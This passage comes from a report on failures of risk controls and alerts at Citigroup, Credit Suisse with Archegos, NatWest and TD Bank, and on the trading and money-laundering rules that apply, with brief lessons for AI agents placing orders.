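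At 09:07, the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion, but found a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. They went back to PTE and discovered the mistake.

**09:10:30.** After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order. CitiSmart had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

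At 09:31, a second monitoring team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, emailed the Electronic Execution desk about the incident. The order had been inactive for 20 minutes. Nobody answered, and the team followed up four hours later. The covering desk had learned of Citigroup's part in the market fall from a senior manager.

The table follows the basket through the controls. The amounts are rounded, and the 242 suspended orders had already begun to sell.

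| Outcome | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in PTE stopped them | 58 | $248bn |
| CitiSmart did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| CitiSmart suspended them during selling | 242 | $163bn |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Whole basket | 349 | $444bn |

Software therefore stopped or suspended 307 of the 349 orders before any person had understood the problem. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread its sales over the day, so when the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. If the trader had chosen to sell everything at once, a 14-minute delay would have been far too long.

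### Where the two notices differ

In their notices, the Prudential Regulation Authority attributes 65 of the 711 messages to hard blocks, while the FCA reports that hard blocks stopped 58 orders. Both figures can be right, because PTE had one hard block for orders above $2 billion and another for orders above 200 million shares, and an order that exceeded both limits could have produced two messages. Seven such orders would account for the difference.

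The other difference concerns which alerts reached E-Trading Risk and Controls. The team's monitoring system filtered out all but eight alerts of one kind, which each notice calls "information" alerts in one place and "suspension" alerts in another. They were probably suspension alerts, because the Prudential Regulation Authority says the system removed 226 of 234 suspension alerts, which leaves eight. To leave eight of the 284 information alerts, it would have had to remove 276.

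An information alert meant only that a large order had arrived, which may be normal on a trading desk, while a suspension alert meant that a control had already halted an order. If the filter removed 97% of suspension alerts, the team lost the better evidence that something was wrong.

### Citigroup's earlier warnings

A smaller incident in May 2018 had exposed a weakness in the tool that the covering desk was watching in 2022. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares of one company from another bank to Citigroup, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. The Electronic Execution desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part. It did not notice the rejected sale until after the closing auction. By then, Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without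 an offsetting sale, which pushed up the closing price. It lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

The monitoring tool did not rank alerts by value, urgency or anything else, and it did not link related orders. Staff dealt with alerts one after another. Citigroup's own review concluded that the tool should put larger orders first and identify the alerts that staff had to resolve before the auction. In November 2018 the firm told the Prudential Regulation Authority that it would finish the remaining fixes prompted by the incident by the end of March 2019.

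Staff had also got used to PTE's pop-ups. In November 2020 a Delta One trader closed one that correctly warned of a problem with the price limits on a basket. The trader said the desk often got this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. The loss was minor, but this is the clearest sign in either notice that staff had come to take repeated warnings less seriously. The same year, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks in PTE. If managers had tracked how often traders overrode them, they would have known from a very high rate that the warnings were no longer working.

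In May 2021, Citigroup began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. Its risk staff received no alert because a software bug had disabled the control that detected duplicate orders, and the exchange noticed the problem first. Citigroup sent more than a million orders before its technology staff, with the Electronic Execution desk's approval, cancelled the parent order. The bug had gone unnoticed for four months. Any staff who took the absence of duplicate-order alerts during that time as a good sign were relying on a disabled control.

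### Which failures a better response could have mended

At Knight, nobody was responsible for reading the emails. This was the easiest failure to fix, because staff had about 90 minutes between the first email and the market open. One person assigned to read the emails, with the authority to keep SMARS offline until somebody explained them, might have prevented the entire loss. The SEC similarly concluded that a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the accident.

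At Citigroup, the weak cover on 2 May mattered within minutes because the algorithm sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute. If the covering desk had called the trader as soon as the alerts appeared, and the trader had cancelled by 09:00, CitiSmart would have sold roughly $340 million instead of $1.4 billion. The estimate is rough because the pace of selling probably varied. An early call would have reduced Citigroup's loss but might not have prevented much of the fall in share prices.

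Ranking alerts would have helped more in 2018 than in 2022, because in 2018 the desk needed to see one rejected sale before an auction closed. All 284 alerts in 2022 were for large orders from the same basket, so sorting them by size would still have left 284 lines to read. A single grouped alert, such as "one trader, 284 orders, $189 billion", would have been much harder to overlook.

Whoever sets the filter has to fix problems with filtering. But the eight alerts that got through should have been enough to prompt a phone call, and the team took until 09:31 to send an email. More alerts would not necessarily have made the team respond faster. The email also went to the desk that had already failed to respond to the other alerts, instead of to the trader or someone with more authority.

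The ease of clicking through the warnings is harder to judge. The FCA criticised PTE because traders could override every soft warning without reading the list. Forcing them to scroll to the end would have been a poor remedy, because 711 messages take about 24 minutes to read at two seconds a line, and most people would scroll without reading. A short pop-up giving the total value would be better, but the trader was shown one. The second pop-up displayed about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

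A confirmation box usually goes to the person least likely to notice a mistake, because people who have just checked their own work expect the next screen to confirm it. In 2026, for example, a user of the Aave lending protocol ticked a box to approve a $50 million swap. Sending the confirmation to a colleague would probably catch more mistakes than redesigning the box, since a colleague at Citigroup would have had no reason to expect $58 million. The same applies to an AI agent, which may well repeat a misreading when it checks its own order.

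A hard block rejects an order without relying on anyone to respond. Citigroup's New York desk had used one to limit the total value of a basket since May 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by the time of the accident. The London desk had no such limit. It did have a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but only for orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. Either block would have stopped the whole basket if it had covered the London desk's algorithmic orders. The FCA (2024) singled out the absence of a block that would have rejected the entire basket. Citigroup added both blocks to those orders within eleven days.

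Alerts are still needed for errors too small to trigger a hard block. London's new limit was also $4 billion, almost 70 times the size of the intended trade. If a trader entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the limit would not stop the basket, and Citigroup would again depend on soft warnings and on people watching a screen. A limit low enough to stop that error might also stop large trades that clients had requested. Hard blocks are therefore best suited to errors that no legitimate trade could resemble, and human judgement is most useful for smaller errors.

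Citigroup could have found several of these gaps before they caused a loss. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised it for testing its controls one system at a time and never sending a test order through the whole chain. A test with an absurdly large basket would have shown that no block applied to the basket's total. If the staff on duty had not known about the test, it would also have shown whether they called anyone.

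### What EU and UK rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time while it is sending orders. The firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the FCA Handbook's version, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), has the same rule. The FCA Handbook's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* sets the same five-second limit for trading venues.

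The five-second limit applies only to the software. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm needs a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible" after an alert, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. Neither phrase sets a time limit, so a firm that wants one for its staff has to set it itself, for example by requiring someone to acknowledge an urgent alert within two minutes. At Citigroup, the 284 alerts appeared in six seconds, and the regulators criticised how people and filters handled them afterwards.

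Under the regulation, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it, and so must a risk function that does not report to the trader and can challenge them. Citigroup had created E-Trading Risk and Controls in 2018 to meet the independent monitoring requirement, so having the required team was clearly not enough. Firms must also periodically test their communication channels, including procedures for contacting people outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

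Under the regulation, a firm must have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and a policy on when to use it. It must also be able to identify the trader and algorithm behind each order, since otherwise staff might have to cancel everything to stop one fault. After noticing the wrong position, the trader at Citigroup needed several attempts and about three and a half minutes to cancel. At the average pace of selling, Citigroup sold about a quarter of the $1.4 billion during that time. A kill function works only on orders that have not yet traded, so it would have stopped Knight's losses from growing but left the firm with the shares it had already bought.

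The rules on pre-trade controls would have suited Knight's fault better. Firms must set maximum values and volumes for orders and limit the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also count how often a strategy repeats and automatically disable the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Trading therefore stops even if nobody responds, whereas an ordinary alert lets it continue. This is much safer overnight or when a desk is short of staff.

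A firm may override its controls to submit a blocked order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function has to verify the exception and a designated person has to authorise it. This is much stricter than a button that overrides hundreds of soft warnings at once. But traders can undermine the procedure if they can change the limits themselves, because a hard block is then a soft block in practice. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed one of their own blocking limits about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised it. The traders did not know that they needed approval.

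Alerts about possible market manipulation have a slower timetable. A firm's surveillance system must be able to produce them by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The firm must review the system at least once a year, including how well it minimizes false alarms and misses. So the regulation already separates alerts that need immediate action from those that can wait for a considered decision, although it doesn't call them "urgent alerts" and "warnings".

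An investment firm whose AI agent places orders on an exchange would probably have to follow these rules. The FCA's notice describes algorithmic trading as trading where an algorithm automatically determines features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The rules do not cover an agent that pays suppliers or approves loans, although it also makes automated decisions about money.

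### The FCA's 2025 review

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, complied with the regulation. The FCA read their self-assessments and supporting documents, requested further data and met the firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. At many of them, an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's servers.

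The findings on people were more mixed. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for their controls, a milder version of the problem with Knight's emails. Some compliance staff did not understand the controls well enough to challenge the traders. Most firms had clear rules for escalating alerts about market abuse, and some re-examined a random sample of closed alerts. At others, a few staff handled a large volume of alerts, or investigations took longer because there was no formal procedure. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, the regulator used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they made progress.

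The review gives good evidence that these ten firms had the blocks that Knight and Citigroup lacked. It contains no findings about kill functions or how quickly staff responded to real-time alerts, so it doesn't establish whether their staff would have answered the 284 alerts any faster.

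## Credit Suisse and Archegos: limit breaches before a risk committee

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had about a year to respond to its alerts, whereas Citigroup's staff had minutes. From spring 2020, Credit Suisse's risk systems showed that one client, Archegos Capital Management, was far over its limits. A committee of senior executives discussed the client twice. Archegos defaulted in March 2021, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The case is useful because the warnings reached people with the power to act, although no AI agent was involved.

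Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) is the fullest account. A committee of four directors published it after hiring the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. The lawyers conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other data. In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined two of the bank's British subsidiaries £87 million. The regulator's notice adds details about how managers in London approved exceptions to the limits.

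### What the limits measured

Archegos was a family office, a firm that invested the wealth of its founder, Bill Hwang. It did much of its business with Credit Suisse through swaps. If a share rose, the bank paid Archegos the gain, and if it fell, Archegos paid the bank the loss. The bank usually bought the share as a hedge. The bank's main risk was that Archegos would stop paying after a fall, leaving the bank to sell the shares at a loss.

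To cover this risk, Archegos paid a deposit called initial margin when each swap began. In 2019 Credit Suisse cut its standard rate for Archegos's swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The deposit also stayed fixed in dollars. A $7.50 deposit covers 7.5% of a $100 position, but only 5% if the position rises to $150. Archegos could therefore go further over its limits without making new trades.

Credit Suisse monitored two main measures:

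- **Potential exposure** estimated the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of outcomes. The limit was $20 million for most of the period.
- **Scenario exposure** estimated the loss in a specified market crash, after deducting margin. The standard scenario was a 30% fall in share prices in developed markets and a 45% fall in Japan and emerging markets. The limit was $250 million until early 2021.

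Neither limit automatically blocked trades. The bank's policy required approval for any trade that would take Archegos over its potential exposure limit, but the traders did not check that limit before dealing. They left that to Prime Services Risk, a risk team inside the business that served Archegos. A credit risk team independent of that business set the limits.

The breaches resembled warnings more than urgent alerts, except that no other limit held the risk while the bank decided what to do.

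### A year of breaches

By 10 April 2020, Archegos's potential exposure was $203 million, ten times its limit. Its scenario exposure was over the limit in almost every week from mid-July 2020 until the default. The table compares the figures prepared for the committee's first meeting with those from a month before the default.

| Date | Potential exposure | Limit | Scenario exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
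| End of August 2020 | $395m | $20m | $921m | $250m |
| 23 February 2021 | $610m | $50m | $878m | $500m |

Between these dates, potential exposure rose by more than half in dollars but fell from about 20 times its limit to 12 times. Scenario exposure fell slightly in dollars, and from 3.7 times its limit to 1.8 times. An executive who saw only the multiples might have thought the problem was easing, when much of the improvement came from higher limits.

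Many people at Credit Suisse knew about the problem with Archegos. From November 2019, the two co-heads of Prime Services and the head of the bank's equities business received a weekly report on a few clients that needed senior attention, including Archegos. The credit risk team received reminders about the breach of the limit on potential exposure almost every week from April 2020 to February 2021. On 3 September 2020, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that he no longer trusted the business's own risk team to stand up to clients, and the supervisor agreed that the team was not doing enough.

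The warnings reached senior managers but not the top executives. The chief executive of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer did not recall hearing of Archegos before 24 March 2021, two days before the default.

### The committee's two decisions

Credit Suisse created the Counterparty Oversight Committee after another hedge fund, Malachite, defaulted in March 2020. The bank lost $214 million on the default, after earning $6.85 million in revenue over the whole relationship. The committee was supposed to find clients whose risk was out of proportion to the revenue they brought in, and to decide what to do about them. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer co-chaired it.

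The committee met about once a month for 90 minutes and usually reviewed four or five clients. Its members typically received the papers in the 24 hours before the meeting. Archegos was one of five clients at the first meeting, on 29 September 2020, so an even split of the time would have given it 18 minutes.

The committee heard that the two risk teams had already agreed on four steps. New trades would need more margin, and $500 million of hard-to-sell shares had moved elsewhere. The business would discuss an extra charge with Archegos because its portfolio had become heavily weighted towards bets on rising prices. Finally, its swaps would move to another British subsidiary with a higher appetite for risk, which would make the breach look smaller without making Archegos a safer client.

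The committee decided that the credit risk team should report any changes and that members would "revisit the counterparty at a future meeting". It set no deadline for ending the breaches and no date for the next discussion. It also asked for two further analyses, which nobody provided, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

The committee next discussed Archegos 160 days later, on 8 March 2021. Archegos now had swap positions of $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client. This time the committee decided to move Archegos within a couple of weeks to "dynamic margining", under which its deposit would rise with the value and concentration of its positions. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for another $250 million. The head of Prime Services Risk was responsible, and the target date was April.

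This decision was better in form because it had a named owner, a date and a fallback. But two weeks earlier the bank had sent Archegos a proposal that would have required about $1.3 billion of extra margin, and applying the rules for Archegos's other account would have required $3 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority could not establish how the committee arrived at $250 million.

Archegos ignored the proposal and cancelled three calls about it. Between 11 and 19 March, it withdrew $2.4 billion of surplus margin, nearly ten times what the committee planned to request. Both risk teams approved the payments, which the contract required the bank to make. But the contract also allowed the bank to raise initial margin on three days' notice, and had it done so earlier, it might have kept some or all of the money.

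In the week of 22 March, several of Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply. On 24 March, the credit risk team still reported no immediate concerns about the client. That evening, Archegos told Credit Suisse that it could not meet the next day's margin calls of more than $2.8 billion. The bank declared a default on 26 March, 18 days after the committee met and before the committee's April target.

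The bank bore more than half of the roughly $10 billion that Archegos's brokers lost. Its loss was about 160 times the $34 million of revenue that the committee's September papers showed for 2018, 2019 and part of 2020.

### Why the breaches did not lead to action

Limit breaches were common at Credit Suisse. In October 2020, its internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches across its trading clients. New trading or collateral movements had caused 180 of them, which had been open for 47 days on average. Market movements had caused the other 824, which had been open for 100 days on average. (The Prudential Regulation Authority dates these figures to October 2022, but they were already in Credit Suisse's 2021 report.) The auditors partly blamed the lack of any timetable for resolving breaches. The credit risk team was also short of staff.

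Risk staff had another reason to discount potential exposure. The bank changed how it calculated this measure in January 2020, and some of the large new figures were errors. This resembles the cry-wolf effect. The bank confirmed in February 2021 that the model was accurate, but by then staff had been discounting its results for about a year. Doubts about the model don't fully explain the bank's response to the breaches, because Archegos was also far over its scenario exposure limit.

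Credit Suisse also changed the limits and the tests more readily than it made Archegos reduce its positions:

- From September 2020, the business's risk team judged Archegos against a milder scenario, a 20% fall in developed markets instead of 30%. Scenario exposure dropped from almost 3.5 times the limit to just under twice the limit.
- On 2 October, a senior risk manager in London temporarily raised Archegos's limit under a separate stress test to $900 million. The subsidiary's usual limit was $400 million.
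- In December, the bank moved the swaps to the subsidiary with the higher risk appetite, where Archegos immediately exceeded the $800 million limit.
- In early 2021, it raised both of Archegos's main limits while lowering its internal credit rating.

There were arguments for these changes. The risk teams said that Archegos held easily sold shares in large companies, and the bank was already closing the first subsidiary. A bank may also reasonably raise a limit because it has decided to take more risk. But the London credit team had objected to the October increase, noting that Archegos was already over the proposed limit and that its positions would take several days to sell. The manager who approved the increase did so on the day he received the request, and there is no evidence that he saw these objections.

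Raising a limit can also prevent escalation. Without the October increase, the breach would have become reportable to a London risk committee on 6 October. The bank reported the increase to that committee, which did not discuss it. The bank's rules also required escalation of scenario breaches above $1 billion to its global chief credit officer. If that threshold referred to the amount above the limit, Archegos's $1.4 billion exposure in January 2021 would have required escalation under the old $250 million limit but not under the new $500 million one.

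Risk staff deferred to the business, which made it harder to insist on more margin. The head of Prime Services Risk had previously worked in sales and covered Archegos as a client. When the credit risk team suggested asking Archegos for $1 billion in February 2021, the business's risk team replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The credit risk team had argued the previous October that a sudden increase in margin might damage the relationship. Credit Suisse asked for $750 million instead and received $500 million.

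Nobody was clearly responsible for the Archegos relationship either. Each co-head of Prime Services thought the other was in charge of American swap clients, and the committee invited neither to its September meeting. Several committee members said they would not have focused on clients outside their own part of the bank. With so many executives in the room, each could easily assume that someone else would follow up.

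The committee reviewed Archegos too rarely to keep up with the risk. Between 1 January and 16 February 2021, potential exposure grew from about $30 million to $529 million, although Archegos's swap positions had not changed materially. The committee did not discuss the client during that time. Even monthly discussions would have lagged behind the risk, because the bank's risk committees worked from data that was four to six weeks old. The committee could have compensated by authorising someone to demand more margin between meetings once exposure passed a set level.

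Credit Suisse had moved four Prime Services clients to dynamic margining before Archegos defaulted, and it moved 195 afterwards. Clients may have been more willing to accept new terms by then, but the difference suggests that progress had been slow mainly because the bank gave it low priority, not because of the technology.

### JPMorgan and Société Générale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus funds, lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The London office broke its risk rules 330 times in the first four months of that year, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*. The main public investigation was the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The subcommittee concluded that breaches were "routinely disregarded" (quoted in Treasury & Risk, 2013).

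JPMorgan also changed how it measured risk. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investor website's summary of the investigation, reports that a new model halved the calculated risk overnight. When another set of limits came under pressure, Ina Drew, who ran the office, agreed to raise them and said she did not remember the limit. By 17 April, one limit had been in breach for 71 days, and the excess was 1,074%.

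JPMorgan had also sent reports of the breaches to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The regulator's officials told the Senate that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. Sending a warning to another person is therefore a weak safeguard if that person also has many other concerns.

Société Générale's alerts failed in a different way. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank, hid huge unauthorised positions behind fictitious trades, and the bank lost €4.9 billion closing them in January 2008. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, identified more than 70 alerts about his trading. It found that control staff had generally followed their procedures but had not systematically checked whether his explanations were true. Staff could therefore close each alert after a plausible answer while the problem grew,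 and a manager who tracked only unanswered alerts would have seen little wrong.

### What the public record leaves out

All three cases became public because they ended in enormous losses. If a committee makes a client reduce its positions and no loss follows, there is usually no investigation or published report. Judging by its usual schedule, the Counterparty Oversight Committee probably conducted around 30 client reviews between September 2020 and March 2021. The public knows the details of only two, both of Archegos. The decisions in the other reviews may have been just as vague, or they may have prevented losses.

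Credit Suisse's patience also seemed more reasonable at the September meeting than it does in hindsight, because waiting had worked several times before. In earlier years, Archegos had repeatedly exceeded a different threshold, on how far its portfolio could lean towards rising or falling prices. The bank gave it as long as five months to correct this, and it generally did. Archegos had also met every margin call during the market turmoil of early 2020.

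The analyst's complaint is better evidence than anything people said afterwards, because he wrote it six months before the default. But the investigators chose it from millions of documents when they already knew which client had failed. Credit Suisse's files may well contain similar complaints about clients that never caused a loss.

Two of the committee's decisions would have been weak even if share prices had risen and Archegos had survived. In September, its members knew that the breaches were large but set no deadline. In March, they settled on a fallback of $250 million, although the bank had already asked Archegos for terms worth five times as much.

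The effect of a stronger decision is much less certain. The Prudential Regulation Authority thinks that dealing with the risk earlier would probably have reduced the loss significantly. That is plausible, because Archegos's positions at the bank were worth $9.5 billion in September 2020, less than half their value the following March. But Archegos could have refused the bank's demands and moved to another broker, or a large margin call might have forced it to sell shares and collapse sooner. The case also doesn't show that one person with the same authority would have done better than a committee, since individual managers approved several of the most damaging exceptions.

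The investigation was limited because the bank's board had commissioned it. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net, notes that the investigation's report did not discuss a US rule requiring a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on its risk exposure. If someone senior read those quarterly reports, the warnings may have reached a higher level of the bank than the published account suggests.

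The auditors' count of 1,004 breaches is less selective because it covered many clients and came before the Archegos default. It is good evidence that long breaches were common at Credit Suisse, but a count of open breaches still misses most of those that staff resolve quickly. If a bank has eleven new breaches a day, and staff close ten within a day while the other stays open for 100 days, about 110 breaches will be open on any given date. Of those, 100 will be long ones, even though only one in eleven new breaches becomes long. To judge how well a committee responds to warnings, an auditor would need a record of every breach, including closed ones, that shows whether each ended because the client's risk fell or because someone raised the limit.

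## Money-laundering alerts: ranking a queue too long to review

In 2018, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a backlog of more than 70,000 money-laundering alerts, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the part of the US Treasury that enforces money-laundering rules. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing the backlog would have kept ten people busy for a year. Credit Suisse, by comparison, had about 1,000 open limit breaches in 2020.

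In 2021, a London court fined the British bank NatWest for failing to monitor a customer properly. NatWest's staff had investigated a series of alerts about the customer and closed them without reporting the customer. TD Bank, which pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in 2024, had left most of its transactions out of its monitoring system, so they raised no alerts. Both banks used conventional software, but a bank that relies on AI agents could fail in either way.

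### From alert to report

Monitoring software compares transactions with rules called scenarios, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as part of its plea. When transactions match a scenario, the software raises an alert. Several cash deposits of $9,000 in one week might trigger one. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals often split larger sums, a practice known as structuring.

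A first-level analyst then reviews the alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on using large language models for this work, lists three possible outcomes: the analyst may find a harmless explanation, keep monitoring the customer or escalate the alert for a deeper investigation. At TD, the "Detection" team did the first review and the "Further Investigation" team did the second. Branch employees can also report a customer without waiting for the software.

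If the second-level investigator still finds the activity suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. US banks must file one for transactions totalling at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that someone is evading the reporting rules or that the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose. They generally have 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts. In the UK, each bank has a nominated officer who considers reports from staff and decides whether to make a report to the National Crime Agency.

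Often nothing limits the risk while these alerts wait, even though their 30-day deadline makes them look like warnings. FinCEN found that TD had no process for restricting customers who were the subject of a SAR. Between 2018 and 2021, accounts that staff had asked to close took in more than $5 billion while awaiting closure. A temporary cap on a customer's deposits would let a bank investigate for a few weeks without letting the possible harm grow.

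### Why an unreported alert may still be real

Banks often track their SAR conversion rate, the share of alerts that lead to a suspicious activity report. Public figures for this rate are scarce. The rate can be low because many alerts are false positives or because analysts miss real suspicious activity. *CyberAId* (2026), which proposes a system of AI agents for financial firms, attributes a "structural false-positive problem" at e-money institutions to rule-based monitoring.

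If *P* is the precision of the alerts, *r* is the share of real alerts that analysts report and *w* is the share of false alarms that they report anyway, then

conversion rate = P × r + (1 − P) × w

Suppose that 10% of alerts are real, and that analysts report 60% of those and 2% of the false alarms. The conversion rate is 7.8%. If the analysts become overworked and report only 20% of the real alerts, it falls to 3.8%, although the alerts are as good as before. A manager who saw only the conversion rate might conclude that the software was producing more false alarms and raise its thresholds. The software would then miss real cases in addition to those the analysts miss.

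A suspicious activity report (SAR) doesn't prove that a crime took place, since the bank only needs grounds for suspicion to file one. To estimate precision, a bank has to re-examine a sample of alerts with better evidence than the first analyst had. NatWest in effect did this after the police contacted it about one customer in 2016. Before then, it had received 21 alerts and staff reports about the customer without filing a SAR. It then filed 13, some about activity dating back to 2013.

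### NatWest and Fowler Oldfield

Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer, opened an account with NatWest in 2011. *Sentencing Remarks of Mrs Justice Cockerill* (Cockerill, 2021) sets out the facts that NatWest and the prosecution agreed. The bank expected the company to have sales of about £15 million a year and planned to handle no cash for it. Over about five years, Fowler Oldfield deposited £365 million, including £264 million in cash.

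Large cash deposits into a NatWest account began in November 2013. They reached £2.4 million a month by June 2014 and later peaked at £1.8 million a day. Some of the cash arrived at branches in black bin bags that tore under the weight. Between November 2013 and June 2016, the bank's software raised ten alerts about the account and bank staff submitted eleven internal reports.

Different people at the bank held different pieces of the evidence:

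| Evidence | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The company had switched from withdrawing cash to depositing it | The relationship manager, who looked after the account | He accepted the company's explanation, and the investigators relied on his assurances |
| The bank had expected to handle no cash | Staff who kept the customer's records | Investigators could not see these records and did not ask for them |
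| Many of the notes were Scottish, and some smelled musty, as if from long storage | A cash centre in Washington, a town in north-east England | Staff set up a team to watch the deposits and sent three internal reports |
| The National Crime Agency had asked about the company | The bank's financial intelligence unit | The unit's doubts about the manager's explanations did not reach the database that investigators used |

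Investigators assessed each alert separately, without considering what the earlier ones implied together. Suppose an account has a 1% chance of being used for laundering, and each independent alert doubles the odds. After one alert the chance is only about 2%, but after five it is 24%. The same rule raised four of Fowler Oldfield's alerts, so they were not fully independent and should have increased suspicion by less than this. Even so, an investigator who starts from 1% each time will keep finding that the latest alert isn't enough.

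Most of the investigations took place at a new office with inexperienced staff and high turnover. The office emphasised closing alerts within 30 days, a target that can be met with wrong decisions, and many of its investigators put speed ahead of thoroughness.

The software also wrongly recorded cash paid in at cash centres as cheques, which had looser rules or none. NatWest sometimes switched the cheque rules off because they raised too many alerts. In December 2013, a month after the large cash deposits began, a data-cleaning exercise changed Fowler Oldfield's risk rating from high to low. This may have been because the exercise had relabelled the company's business from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores".

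NatWest therefore probably received fewer alerts than it should have, but it had enough to act on. On 30 June 2014, the relationship manager recorded that the change in Fowler Oldfield's business had significant money-laundering implications. The company had deposited about £9.8 million in cash since November. It deposited another £191 million over the next two years, so stopping the deposits that day would have kept about 95% of the cash out of the bank.

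NatWest pleaded guilty to three offences and was fined £264.8 million. It was the first time the FCA had brought criminal charges over money-laundering failings. Cockerill noted that nobody had suggested deliberate rule-breaking or criminal intent. The bank had earned only about £400,000 in fees from Fowler Oldfield, and it made a small loss on the relationship overall because of an unpaid loan.

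NatWest's staff had already opened and investigated the alerts, so ranking them better would have helped little. Grouping them by customer and giving investigators the customer's file would have helped more. NatWest later required staff to escalate and review repeated decisions not to report the same account.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank left about 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024). The bank excluded from monitoring most cheques and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that handles many American wage and bill payments. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

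If laundering had been spread evenly across TD's transactions, a detector that caught 90% of the laundering it screened would have caught only about 7% of the total (0.08 × 0.90). The real share is unknown, because criminals do not choose payment methods at random. Better scenarios or analysts could not have found laundering in payments the system never screened.

TD's managers knew about many of the gaps. Employees proposed a scenario for domestic clearing-house payments in 2012, and a senior manager rejected it. The bank added no new scenarios between 2014 and 2022. Executives wanted costs to stay flat from year to year, and more alerts would have needed more analysts. FinCEN's order describes several decisions in which the expected number of alerts mattered more than the risk. (TD admitted the facts in its plea but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.)

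- **High-risk countries.** After auditors found that the list of monitored countries was out of date, managers approved only changes that would leave the number of false alarms the same or reduce it. Staff could remove countries that were no longer high-risk, but they could not add new ones. Adding all the high-risk countries to the cash-machine scenarios would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%.
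- **Zelle payments.** TD first monitored this payment service with scenarios designed for other products. From 2020, one of them raised an alert when an account received at least $10,000 in five business days. Zelle limited customers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender would have had to use a whole month's allowance within a week to trigger it.
- **Business cash deposits.** In 2011, managers "paused" a scenario for large cash deposits into business accounts. It stayed off for at least ten years. FinCEN calculated that it would have raised more than 150 alerts about one group of customers.

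TD also adjusted its scenarios largely to improve the SAR conversion rate and reduce false alarms. A bank can improve both figures by narrowing what it looks for, because laundering that raises no alert affects neither. FinCEN estimated that TD failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion.

Employees noticed some of what the software missed. Branch staff reported two members of a network led by Da Ying Sze, who had laundered more than $470 million through the bank. A manager told them to stop sending reports about the pair for six months because an investigation was already open. Some branch employees took such instructions to mean that the activity was acceptable. The manager could have merged new reports into the open case, so that branches could keep reporting without creating duplicate alerts for investigators.

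TD's narrow coverage kept its review queue shorter than it should have been. In 2023, tests of a replacement system suggested that the bank would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff. A bank that monitors everything but cannot review every alert at least knows how many it has left unopened and what they concern, and can use that number to argue for more staff. A manager at TD would not have had that number, because the missing alerts were never generated.

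TD could also easily have found the gap without reviewing any alerts, by comparing the total value of the transactions it processed with the total it screened. Its annual assessments wrongly listed domestic clearing-house payments as covered because nobody had tested which transactions entered the monitoring system.

### Ranking by expected loss per minute

An analyst with a long queue should start with the alerts where a minute of work is likely to prevent the most harm. The score for each alert is

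score = (p × L) / t

where *p* and *L* are the probability and avoidable loss from the earlier test of whether an alert is worth checking, now estimated for each alert, and *t* is the review time. Suppose the analyst has 90 minutes and three alerts:

| Alert | Probability | Avoidable loss | Review time | Expected loss | Expected loss per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
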